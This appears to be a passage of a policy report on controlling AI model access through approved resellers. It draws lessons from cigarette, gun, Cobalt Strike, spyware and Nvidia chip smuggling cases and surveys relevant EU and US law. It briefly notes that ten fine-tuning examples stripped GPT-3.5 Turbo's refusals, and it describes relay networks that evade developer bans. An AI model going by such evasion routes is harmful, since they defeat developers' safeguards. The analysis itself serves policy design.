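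Other evidence favours the agreement. Total cigarette seizures fell only from 4.53 billion in 2005 to 3.36 billion in 2014, so weaker customs enforcement can't explain an 84% fall for one manufacturer. The company introduced its tracing system gradually, which could account for some of the delay. The Commission considers it plausible that better supply chain control and customs pressure together pushed smugglers toward other brands.

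*Assessment of the European Union's illicit trade agreements* (Joossens, Gilmore and colleagues, 2015) argues that manufacturers' payments for seized cigarettes were far too small to deter anyone. The payments came to about €8.3 million a year, compared with an estimated €10 billion a year in lost tax. Smugglers had also switched to smaller loads. In Poland the average seizure in 2011 was about 5,200 cigarettes, roughly a tenth of the minimum that triggered a payment.

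Their other main objection is that the manufacturers decided which seized cigarettes were genuine, and paid nothing for counterfeits. Philip Morris classified 92% of the seized cigarettes bearing its brands as counterfeit in 2011, but a study it commissioned estimated that only 16% of the illicit Philip Morris cigarettes smoked in the EU were counterfeit. Large seizures may contain more counterfeits than the market as a whole, so the gap does not prove dishonesty. One member state checked 124 of the manufacturers' classifications and found no errors. Still, when the company that would have to pay also examines the evidence, its findings need more checking than this.

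By a rough calculation, a manufacturer loses money by selling to smugglers only if p × m is greater than 1, where p is the fraction of those containers that customs seize and m is the payment for each seized container as a multiple of the profit on it. The Commission describes the payment as usually "several times" the profit. If it were five times and customs seized 10% of the containers, the manufacturer would expect to pay back only half its profit. The fivefold rate would have raised this to two and a half times the profit, but seizures never reached the threshold for it.

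The agreement with Philip Morris expired in 2016. By then the EU had adopted its own tracing law, which since 2019 has required a unique code on every packet of cigarettes. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of the Tobacco Products Directive* (2026) lists this system among the provisions that take the most resources to run.

Criminals have moved production into the EU. The European Court of Auditors' *Combating the illicit trade in tobacco in the EU* (2026) reports illegal factories in almost all member states. A factory typically lasts two to four months but can recover its set-up costs within weeks. According to EU Reporter (2026), a study by the accounting firm KPMG put the illicit share of EU cigarette consumption at 10.3% in 2025, and counterfeits are now the largest part of it. A tobacco manufacturer commissions KPMG's annual studies and critics dispute them,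 but the Court of Auditors found no reliable independent estimate.

The auditors also concluded that nobody had clearly shown that the two agreements still in force, with British American Tobacco and Imperial, were useful. EU officials had never issued a notice of non-compliance under either. This could mean that both companies have complied perfectly since 2010, or that auditing was too limited to find violations. The Commission had earlier admitted devoting only limited resources to auditing Philip Morris.

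### Five conditions for a working dealer regime

The three trades suggest that licensing dealers works best when investigators can trace each unit to the dealer who sold it, there are few enough dealers to supervise, someone independent inspects them, the supplier loses money when its goods leak, and people who lose access to the leaked goods can't easily find a substitute.

The fourth condition strongly affected how seriously companies took the others. Masters had traceable shipments and a monitoring system, but gained more by filling orders than by reporting them. The Milwaukee dealer changed its practices when publicity threatened its business. The fifth condition determines whether a well-run regime reduces harm or only changes where the product comes from, as happened with cigarettes.

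| Condition | Opioids | Guns | Cigarettes | Hosted models | Leaked or open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traceable units | Yes, by shipment | Yes, to the first buyer | By case, and since 2019 by packet | Each request leads to an account, but perhaps not to a person | Only if each customer's copy carries a different fingerprint |
| Few dealers | Few large distributors, but many pharmacies | No | Four main manufacturers, but many traders after them | Few clouds, but many resellers and integrators | No; anyone with a copy can distribute it |
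| Independent inspection | Possible, but slow | Rare | Limited | Possible, but no outside inspector has a regular role | No |
| Cost to the supplier of a leak | Small until the lawsuits | Usually small | Tax on large seizures | No automatic penalty | Lost sales, but no automatic penalty |
| Scarce substitutes | No; heroin and fentanyl | Partly; old, stolen and home-made guns | No; counterfeits and cheap whites | Only for abilities that open-weight models lack | No; one copy can supply everyone |

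### Why hosted models can be easier to control than pills

The provider of a hosted model can stop a customer from using it after the sale, which distributors of medicines, guns and tobacco can't do. If the provider discovers on Thursday that a reseller approved a fraudster on Monday, it can refuse the fraudster's requests from that day on. The provider can also inspect every request if it retains the text, whereas ATF might not visit a gun dealer for years.

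It also helps that only a few cloud providers run the strongest closed models, so a developer could audit all of them. Integrators and resellers further down the chain are more like gun dealers, since there are thousands of them and they have little contact with the developer. The gun studies suggest that a developer could start by sending test buyers to the few with the highest rates of banned accounts.

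The missing condition is that leaks must cost the seller money. The developer or its cloud provider may lose money when a relay pays with a stolen card, which gives it a good reason to investigate, but both profit from the relay's customers when it pays full price. A developer could write a tobacco-style charge into its reseller contracts, requiring an intermediary to pay a fixed sum for each banned user found on its service, whether or not it was at fault. But if the developer found only 2% of these users, the charge would have to exceed 50 times the profit from each one before careless selling lost money. The developer would also need someone other than the intermediary to count banned users, because the intermediary would have a financial reason to undercount them, just as cigarette manufacturers had a reason to call their own products counterfeit.

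Substitutes limit what even a well-designed channel can achieve. A person who wants help with an ordinary phishing email can use an open-weight model, so losing access to Claude is a minor inconvenience. An ability that only the best closed models have, such as finding serious flaws in well-tested software, may have no substitute for several months. The channel is most useful during that period, which distillation can shorten.

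### Why one leaked copy of the weights is enough

Licensing dealers in physical goods can work even if some of the goods leak. If a distributor diverts 1% of ten million pills, users get 100,000 pills, and they need more once those are gone. Each new pill also has to get past the controls, so halving the leak roughly halves the supply from that source.

Model weights can be copied without limit, so a single leak could supply everyone with the hardware to run the model. Suppose 200 approved organisations each hold a copy that they could extract, and each has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year. If the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one that year is about 87%. Halving each organisation's risk would still leave a 63% chance. Deleting one copy of a leaked model would do almost nothing to reduce the supply, whereas customs officers who seize a container of cigarettes remove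 ten million of them from the market.

A unique fingerprint in each customer's copy, like a gun's serial number, would let the developer trace a leaked copy to the customer that held it. The developer could then stop supplying that customer with new models, and perhaps sue it. This might make other customers more careful, but it would not recover the copy. A developer therefore gains more by giving weights to very few organisations than by supervising many of them well. If five organisations held the weights instead of 200, each with the same 1% risk, the chance of a leak in a year would be about 5%.

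## Did approved-buyer rules work for hacking tools, spyware and AI chips?

Software makers had to worry about a single leaked copy long before AI developers did. Hired teams use a program called Cobalt Strike to test an organisation's defences by imitating an intruder who is already inside the network, but criminals can use it for real intrusions. According to the security firm Recorded Future, Strategic Cyber recognised this danger when it began selling the program in 2012, so it vetted buyers and charged high fees.

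The company also offered a trial version for immediate download. Someone removed the restrictions that tied it to a licence, and the cracked copies spread through criminal marketplaces. By the mid-2010s pirated versions were a standard tool for intruders, according to Britain's National Crime Agency. The legal product came with free training guides and videos, so criminals needed little skill or money to use it.

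Cobalt Strike also puts a number linked to the customer's licence into the attack programs it generates, so an investigator who finds such a program on a victim's computer may be able to work out whose copy made it. This helps identify a customer who misuses or loses a licensed copy. But crackers can change the number, and if hundreds of criminals use the same cracked copy, its number doesn't identify any of them.

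### What the takedowns achieved

Fortra, which bought Cobalt Strike in 2020, could not switch off the cracked copies. In April 2023 it announced a campaign with Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a group that health organisations use to share security information. The campaign targeted the servers that intruders use to send commands to infected computers. Researchers can find many of these servers by scanning the internet, and the hosting companies can then disconnect them.

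The campaign has seized more than 200 web domains, according to Fortra. In 2024, police led by the National Crime Agency reported 690 malicious installations to 129 internet service providers in 27 countries. Within a week, 593 of the installations (86%) were offline.

In 2025 Fortra announced that the number of unauthorized copies "observed in the wild" had fallen by 80% in two years. ITPro describes this as a daily count. Fortra did not explain how it counted the copies or publish the underlying numbers.

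A daily count can fall even if criminals set up as many servers as before. Suppose they start ten a day and each lasts 35 days, so 350 are running on an average day. If takedowns shorten each server's life to seven days, only 70 are running, or 80% fewer. Faster takedowns probably explain at least part of Fortra's figure, because the company also reports that the average time from detection to takedown fell to less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. Faster takedowns still hurt criminals, who may lose contact with a victim's network before they finish an attack, but the lower count doesn't show that 80% of them gave up Cobalt Strike.

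It also doesn't show that attacks fell. Fortra did not report what criminals used instead, but Microsoft had warned in August 2022, months before the campaign began, that attackers were adopting Sliver, a free open-source program with similar abilities. Criminals can use Sliver without cracking it or getting its developers' approval.

### How resellers hide the buyer of spyware

Spyware companies sell tools for secretly reading messages and listening through a target's phone, and they commonly say they sell only to approved governments. Many of these sales go through intermediaries. *Mythical Beasts*, a study for the Atlantic Council (Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold, 2026), divides these mainly into brokers and resellers. A broker typically buys a method of breaking into a device and sells it to a spyware company, a government or another broker. A reseller obtains the rights to a finished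 product and sells it with training and support, sometimes under another name.

Intermediaries can make a forbidden sale possible. Bangladesh bans direct trade with Israel, but in 2018 it bought Israeli surveillance technology through resellers in Hungary and Thailand. In 2021 it bought from Intellexa, the group behind the Predator spyware, through a longer chain. Intellexa's reseller Passitora sold the product to Toru Group, a Swiss company operating from the British Virgin Islands. Anyone who checked only Passitora's sale would have seen a company as the buyer, not Bangladesh's government.

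A reseller can also belong to the spyware company whose products it sells. QuaDream, an Israeli company, set up InReach in 2017 solely to promote QuaDream's products outside Israel. Roberts and colleagues report that it did this to get around EU export rules. In Mexico, intermediaries concealed both the Pegasus spyware and its maker, Israel's NSO Group, by writing vague and misleading contracts.

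These examples show how concealment works but not how common it is. Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Policymakers Ignore Spyware Middlemen Driving Global Proliferation*, puts the market at more than 500 entities in over 40 countries. The Atlantic Council warns that its data almost certainly undercount brokers and resellers. Its 2026 study relied heavily on anonymous interviews, some with people who work as intermediaries.

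Interviewees said that each broker adds 10% to 15% to the price of an attack method. Three brokers each adding 15% would raise the price by 52%. MATIC, which resold Pegasus to Poland's Central Anticorruption Bureau, charged a markup of nearly $1.5 million. Intermediaries help spyware spread, but their markups also put some of it out of reach of smaller states and agencies. AI relays don't limit access in this way, because their customers usually pay less than the developer's list price.

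### When the approved buyer is the abuser

Poland's anticorruption bureau was a real government agency with lawful duties, so an identity check would have found nothing wrong. But Citizen Lab, a Canadian research institute, found that someone had repeatedly hacked Krzysztof Brejza's phone with NSO's Pegasus spyware in 2019, while he ran the main opposition party's election campaign. To prevent this, NSO would have needed to know whose phones its customer was targeting and be willing to object.

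Documents in a lawsuit brought by WhatsApp showed that NSO had some power to act against abuse, since it had cut off ten government customers for it. In December 2024 a US federal judge found NSO liable for hacking about 1,400 WhatsApp users' devices, despite its argument that its customers, not the company, operated Pegasus. A jury awarded $167 million in punitive damages in 2025, which the judge later cut to about $4 million.

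A spyware company's claim that it has lost control of its product may be true or just convenient. The chief executive of Memento Labs said that a client had misused outdated versions of the company's spyware. Roberts and colleagues treat this as evidence that companies can lose control of old versions once resellers are involved, but Memento also had an obvious interest in blaming its client.

Sanctions have put pressure on these companies without closing the market. In 2021, the US government added NSO and Candiru, another Israeli spyware maker, to its Entity List, which restricts American exports to them. In 2024, it imposed financial sanctions on people and companies linked to Intellexa. But The Record reports that the American firm Integrity Partners later invested in Saito Tech, which makes Candiru's spyware, and that seven new resellers and brokers appeared in 2024.

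Roberts and colleagues recommend that intermediaries bidding for government contracts disclose their suppliers, investors and parent companies. They also propose voluntary certification, which would give careful resellers faster export licences for low-risk sales. Certification would reward firms that are willing to be open, but a broker whose customers pay for secrecy has little reason to apply. Governments would still have to find and penalise such brokers.

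### How restricted Nvidia chips reached China

AI chips are physical goods, but many firms that sell them also sell access to computing over the internet. Nvidia designs the most widely used chips. Companies such as Super Micro and Lenovo build them into servers, which they sell to data centres and resellers. The United States requires a licence to ship advanced AI chips to China. People outside the trade know little about how many are smuggled there. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

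The largest known case involves Super Micro. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes an indictment unsealed in March 2026. Prosecutors allege that Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker, and Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, worked with a broker, Willy Sun, to sell servers to buyers in China. They say a company in Southeast Asia ordered about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 as if for its own use, and a shipping firm then put them in unmarked boxes and sent them on. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

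Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang is a fugitive. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro or Nvidia, and Super Micro says the men broke its policies.

Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) describes a later indictment that shows how a buyer might get around a seller's ban. Around February 2025, Super Micro's compliance staff stopped sales to Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers, while acknowledging in a text message that Megaspeed was the real buyer. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own no-sell list in June. In July, according to prosecutors, Liaw urged a Chinese executive, Shuwei Shao, to order 256 more servers quickly to gain early market share.

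Megaspeed says its business is lawful. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers that Nvidia had no evidence that Megaspeed had diverted its chips.

Smugglers have also bought chips inside the United States. An investigation called Operation Gatekeeper found a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of chips, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025). The Wire China reports that a Texas businessman bought thousands of Nvidia chips from Lenovo through a Houston shell company. Prosecutors say that workers in a US warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with labels for a nonexistent brand, "SANDKYAN".

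### What checks on buyers can catch

Before a sale, a chip seller can ask who owns the buyer, where the servers will go, and whether that site has enough electricity to run them. It can also compare the order with the buyer's business. The supposed buyer in a Tampa case was Janford Realtor, a firm with no obvious need for AI chips. It had never completed a property deal, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

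These checks sometimes work. The Daily Signal describes a criminal complaint against three men who allegedly tried to order 750 servers for about $170 million in the names of Thai companies, including 600 with chips that needed a licence for China. The attempt had apparently collapsed by February 2024, and Nvidia and Super Micro had tipped off the authorities. Nvidia told CRN that the men had failed its checks and received no chips from it (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*). Super Micro's checks could therefore stop a suspicious outsider, but in the $2.5 billion case they allegedly failed to stop one of its own board members.

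After delivery, a seller or official can visit the buyer to see whether the servers are still there, which is called an end-use check. In August 2025 Super Micro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers at the Southeast Asian buyer's storage sites. Prosecutors allege that the inspectors saw dummies, non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China. Some of the dummies later reappeared when the Commerce Department visited. The night before that visit, a camera recorded Sun and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers.

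The conspirators could prepare because they knew the inspectors were coming. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objects that the proposed US law allows "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or at short notice. Rehman has no legal training, but the conspirators' use of the hair dryer supports this objection. A surprise visit would still need inspectors who can tell a working server from a replica.

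### Asking the chip where it is

The Chip Security Act would also allow location checks by internet signal. In a common proposal, a trusted computer in a known place, such as Singapore, sends an unpredictable number to a chip. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns it at once. The signature proves which chip answered, and the delay limits how far the chip can be from the computer.

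Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip allows at most 100 kilometres of distance. If the answer takes four milliseconds, the chip is within about 400 kilometres of Singapore. An answer from Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would take at least 45 milliseconds. A slow connection can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but a smuggler could make it seem closer only by using a signal that travels faster than signals do in fibre.

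A replica server would fail this check because it doesn't have the key. However, the system depends on nobody being able to copy the key out of a chip. Regulators would also need a rule for chips that stop responding, since a chip might be in China or just broken or unplugged. The rule could require an inspection within days or ban new sales to that buyer.

Nvidia representatives told Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, that the company could build the safeguards, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's trade association had called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their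 own chips and could show which country the chips are in, but a smuggler would have no reason to install it. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia promised tighter export safeguards, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* (2026).

### Why Chinese developers did not need to own the chips

Even a perfect location check would not show who was using a chip. A developer in Beijing can rent servers in Malaysia, send its training data over the internet and download the finished model's weights. The chips stay where the seller delivered them, so they pass every location check.

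This is apparently common. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, chairman Tim Scott cited reports of Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or resold chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

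Renting AI chips remotely was often legal until the United States tightened its rules in November 2026. To enforce a limit on remote use, a data-centre operator has to check who owns its customers, as an AI reseller does under Anthropic's regional rule, and whether those customers are renting for someone else.

### The three cases compared

| | Cobalt Strike | Spyware | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
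| What leaked | Working copies | Mostly use: approved governments chose improper targets, and resellers reached hidden buyers | Goods, and later use through rented servers |
| Who had reason to look away | Hosting companies, mildly; Fortra earned nothing from cracked copies | Spyware companies, resellers and the governments that bought from them | Sales staff, server makers, data centres and Nvidia |
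| What reduced the leak | Seizing domains and disconnecting servers | Cutting off some customers; lawsuits and sanctions, with unclear effect | Checks before sale stopped some orders; the effect on total smuggling is unknown |
| What the measures missed | Other hacking tools, and servers between takedowns | Abuse by customers that the seller did not want to lose | Shell companies, replica servers and remote use |

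Money helps explain why Fortra pursued leaks more energetically than the other sellers. A cracked copy brings Fortra no revenue and damages its product's reputation, while a chip bound for China earns the seller as much as any other. The US government has tried to change this with penalties. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over smuggled semiconductor technology in twelve months. More than half came from Applied Materials, which paid $252 million, twice the value of the chipmaking equipment it had illegally shipped to China. But Applied Materials does not sell AI chips, and the Super Micro prosecution has so far targeted individuals rather than the company.

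### Which cases resemble hosted models, and which resemble weights?

Hosted access is most like spyware sold with a continuing service, or servers rented by the hour. The provider can cut off an abusive customer, as NSO did ten times, if it sees the abuse and is willing to lose the revenue. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 to vetted cybersecurity partners, but vetting shows only that a partner has a legitimate job. Someone has to examine how the partner uses the model to see whether it is attacking systems it has no permission to test.

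Megaspeed's alleged tactic of using a Japanese buyer could also defeat bans on hosted access. If a developer bans a company by name, the company can return through a reseller under another name. Developers and cloud providers would therefore benefit from quickly sharing lists of banned customers and their owners.

Leaked weights are more like cracked copies of Cobalt Strike, but probably harder to suppress. Fortra's campaign worked because intruders needed servers to communicate with victims, and anyone scanning the internet could find many of those servers. Someone can run a leaked model on a private machine without exposing anything. Takedowns could still target websites that offer the model for download or sell access to it, but they would do little against a well-organised group that already had a copy.

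The lesson of the replica servers also applies to locked copies of a model on a customer's premises. An inspector who counts machines and reads their labels can't tell whether someone has copied the weights. A location check can't detect copying either, because the original machine would still answer correctly after the theft. Secure hardware could warn the developer that someone has tampered with the machine if it sent signed statements often and automatically.

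## What legal force stands behind an authorized channel?

US prosecutors could charge the alleged Super Micro smugglers because export law applies to anyone who knowingly moves a restricted chip, whether or not they agreed to a contract. An AI developer's terms bind only the people who accepted them, so Anthropic can sue the hospital's integrator for breach of contract but usually can't sue the nurse.

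A US appeals court explained the difference between contract and copyright in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a case about a phone directory on CD-ROM. The licence in the box banned commercial use, and the court held the buyer to it. The court added that the licence would not bind someone who found the disc in the street. Only copyright, which applies to everyone, would limit what the finder could do with it.

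A relay's operator has often accepted the developer's terms, perhaps under a false name, and the developer can sue for breach if it can find the operator. It usually can't bring that claim against the relay's customers, because they haven't accepted the terms. The developer could also claim that the relay induced its account suppliers to break their own contracts, or rely on laws against unauthorized computer access. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* says the US computer-fraud statute fits fairly directly when people use fraudulent credentials, but warns that indictments of people in China would be hard to enforce. Civil judgments against them would be just as hard to collect.

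### Why a sale gives up control

A developer that sells copies of a model instead of access faces another obstacle, called exhaustion. The owner of a patent or copyright can control the first sale of an item, but the buyer can generally resell it.

Lexmark sold printer cartridges at a discount to customers who agreed to use them once and not resell them. Other companies bought the empty cartridges, refilled them and sold them. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), the US Supreme Court held that Lexmark could not use its patents against those companies, because it had given up its patent rights in each cartridge by selling it. Lexmark could still sue the customers who had broken the agreement, but few manufacturers want to sue thousands of their own customers.

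The EU's Court of Justice applied similar reasoning to downloads in *UsedSoft v. Oracle* (2012). Oracle's customers paid one fee to download a program and use it indefinitely, under a licence that banned transfers. The court treated this as a sale, so customers could resell their licences despite the ban if they stopped using their own copies. But they could not split a licence for 25 users and sell only the seats they didn't need.

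Neither ruling helps someone who wants to resell access to Claude on Bedrock. The customer receives answers for as long as it pays and never owns a copy of the model, so no sale exhausts the developer's rights. An on-site installation is closer to the Oracle case, because a copy is on the customer's premises. But if the customer rents that copy for a fixed term, on machines the developer or cloud provider controls, the arrangement looks much less like a sale.

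### When can a supplier choose its dealers?

Competition law may also limit how a developer chooses its sellers. In selective distribution, a supplier sells only through approved dealers and forbids them to sell to unapproved ones. The EU's leading recent case is *Coty Germany v. Parfümerie Akzente* (2017), in which the perfume maker Coty barred its approved shops from selling through outside platforms such as Amazon. The Court of Justice allowed selective distribution of luxury goods if the supplier chooses dealers by objective quality standards, applies those standards equally to every applicant, and demands no more than the product requires. It held that a platform ban could meet this test.

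Safety checks on resellers could probably meet it too, since careful selling matters more for a model that can help write malware than for perfume. A developer that accepts or refuses firms at its sole discretion, as Anthropic does in its partner programme, would find it harder to prove equal treatment. But the developer may not need to prove it, because an EU exemption gives suppliers and dealers more freedom when neither has more than 30% of its market.

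The exemption generally doesn't cover agreements that stop approved retailers from selling to end users. The European Commission's guidelines accept an exception when a restriction is needed to enforce a public ban on selling dangerous substances to certain customers. A developer that tells resellers to refuse certain users therefore has a stronger legal position when a law also bans sales to those users.

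### Does copyright protect a model's weights?

Copyright would let a developer sue infringers it has no contract with, but it is unsettled whether model weights qualify, because US law requires a human author. A developer could argue that its engineers shape the weights by choosing the data and design, much as a photographer's choices shape a photograph. An opponent could reply that an automatic process set each of the billions of numbers, and that nobody chose or could have predicted any of them.

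Trade-secret law protects weights only while they remain secret. It would help Anthropic against someone who stole its weights, but it wouldn't help Moonshot AI against someone who downloads Kimi, because Kimi's weights are public. If copyright doesn't apply either, an open-weight licence is only a contract. The court in ProCD v. Zeidenberg said that someone who found ProCD's disc in the street would not be bound by its licence, though copyright would still limit their copying. Someone who gets the weights from another user would be in a similar position, but without the copyright limits.

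### Duties under the EU AI Act

A statute can impose duties on companies that have no contract with the developer. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, assigns such duties according to each company's role.

| Role | Who has it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | A developer such as Anthropic | Document the model, inform firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data; for the most capable models, also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents |
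| Provider of an AI system | A firm that sells a product under its own name, such as the hospital's integrator | For high-risk systems: manage risks, design for logging and human oversight, and complete an official assessment |
| Importer | An EU firm that brings in a system bearing a non-EU company's name | For high-risk systems: confirm that the provider completed the assessment and documents |
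| Distributor | Another firm in the chain that makes the system available | For high-risk systems: check the required marking and documents, and stop selling a system it has reason to think breaks the rules |
| Deployer | An organisation that uses the system, such as the hospital | For high-risk systems: follow the instructions, assign human oversight and keep the logs it controls for at least six months |

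A reseller of API access supplies a model rather than a finished system, so it doesn't fit the Act's definition of an importer or distributor well. Even a distributor of a high-risk system, such as AI used in recruitment or in some medical devices, has to check the product's documents but not the buyer's identity. The Act therefore adds little to a developer's power over the resellers in its channel.

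The duties on model developers have applied since 2 August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, since August 2026. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 delays them to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

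A firm takes on the duties of a high-risk system's provider if it puts its own name on such a system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. The original provider must then supply information and help, unless it had clearly specified that its system was not to become high-risk. A developer's written limits on use therefore have legal consequences beyond the contract.

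Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than one third of the computing used to train the original. Cursor probably crossed this threshold with Composer 2, since it estimates that its own training accounted for about three quarters of the computing spent on the final model, and the base model for the rest.

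The ten training examples that removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals would fall far below the threshold. The guideline spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but the size of a modification is a poor measure of its danger.

The guidelines also cover models that reach the EU against the developer's wishes. If a developer has clearly excluded the EU market, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there counts as the model's provider. An integrator supplied by a relay could therefore owe duties it can't fulfill, because it has never seen the model it must document.

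### Is access to a model an export?

The Commerce Department relied on US export law when it made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the law may not have given it that power. The order required a licence to "release" either model to a foreign national. Under the export rules, releasing technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it. But someone who prompts Fable never receives its weights, source code or design, and in 2016 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security said that potential access to technology is not a release.

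The government could answer that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation. The essay compares this with ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the rules don't treat giving a foreign national that version as an export. The order also cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in particular countries, but the order applied to foreign nationals from every country. These arguments are strong, but the courts have had less reason to decide the question since the government lifted the controls on 30 June, a week after a company sued to challenge them.

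Giving a foreign national the weights is a much clearer case, because whoever has them has the technology. Even so, the United States no longer has a specific export category for weights. It created one in January 2025 as part of a wider rule that it soon stopped enforcing. BIS formally deleted the category on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that tightened controls on chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

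### The November rule on remote computing

The November rule limits remote use of advanced chips by regulating their sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security states in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule aims to stop companies from avoiding chip restrictions by using data centres in third countries. A seller needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that supplies significant computing to companies that are based, or have an ultimate parent based, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

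"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, or roughly 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Data centres that share work as one system count together, so an operator can't stay below the limit by dividing a customer's chips among linked sites.

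The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such a customer after buying the chips. Data centres that already served these customers above the threshold must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

BIS had already used a similar ownership test for direct chip sales. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that a Chinese company's subsidiary needs a licence wherever it is located. Neither test does much to limit the grey market in model access, because someone who uses Claude through a relay doesn't need to buy advanced chips or rent 760 of them.

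### Customer checks and pending bills

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report foreigners who train powerful models. A year later, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement. A narrower check applies to Nvidia's H200 chips, which the United States allows into China case by case. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, an exporter must describe the buyer's know-your-customer procedures and list the intended remote users in China and certain other countries.

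Congress is considering more controls on chips. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which concerns rented chips, by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. On 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott approved adding three other export bills to the annual defence bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). One of these bills would bar sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

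The bill that deals most directly with relays is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). As introduced in April, it defines a "fraudulent account network provider" as a foreign entity that knowingly provides accounts so that people or companies in China, Russia or other designated countries can avoid a developer's location limits. It exempts services, such as VPNs, that only disguise a user's location to protect free expression. The president could freeze the assets of those responsible, and officials would have to consider adding them to the Entity List.

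The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) that carrying it out would cost $35 million through 2031. In June the bill's sponsor, Bill Huizenga, offered a version as an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which would put the Commerce Department rather than the State Department in charge of the assessment.

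Both versions have a gap because they allow sanctions only on "entities of concern", which are based in a designated country, controlled from one, or involved in distillation themselves. An independent account supplier in Kenya or Cambodia would meet the definition of a fraudulent account provider but could escape the sanctions. A supplier inside the United States would not meet that definition.

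### Could existing sanctions law reach relays?

Feldman and two co-authors argued in Lawfare in November 2026 that the US government already has the tools to pursue people who sell China access to American models. *The Case for Imposing Costs* proposes that the government first add DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax to the Entity List. The president would then use emergency economic powers to create a sanctions programme that could freeze the assets of individual engineers and relay operators. If the companies continued, the government would freeze their assets too.

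For relays, sanctions would be more useful than the Entity List. That list restricts exports, so if API access isn't an export, a US developer might still be able to serve a listed relay. Asset-freezing sanctions forbid almost all dealings with their target, including services. But the emergency powers behind them don't extend to "informational materials", which, according to the Harvard essay, arguably include a model's answers.

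A relay in Beijing that takes yuan through WeChat may have no assets in the United States to freeze, so sanctions could have a larger effect on authorized sellers. The Treasury can impose civil penalties on a US company that deals with a sanctioned customer, even unknowingly, so a cloud provider or reseller would have a strong reason to find out who is behind an account. Relay operators could respond by changing names, as they already do when a developer bans them.

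The proposed law treats distillation as an attack whenever it breaks the developer's ban on training with its outputs, even if the customer used a real name, and some critics object to this scope. 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, reports concerns that terms of service vary and change often, and that the bill's public list of attackers could depend on AI companies' own accusations. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, proposes punishing industrial-scale fraud but not distillation itself. That rule would protect a channel better, because false identities defeat a seller's checks.

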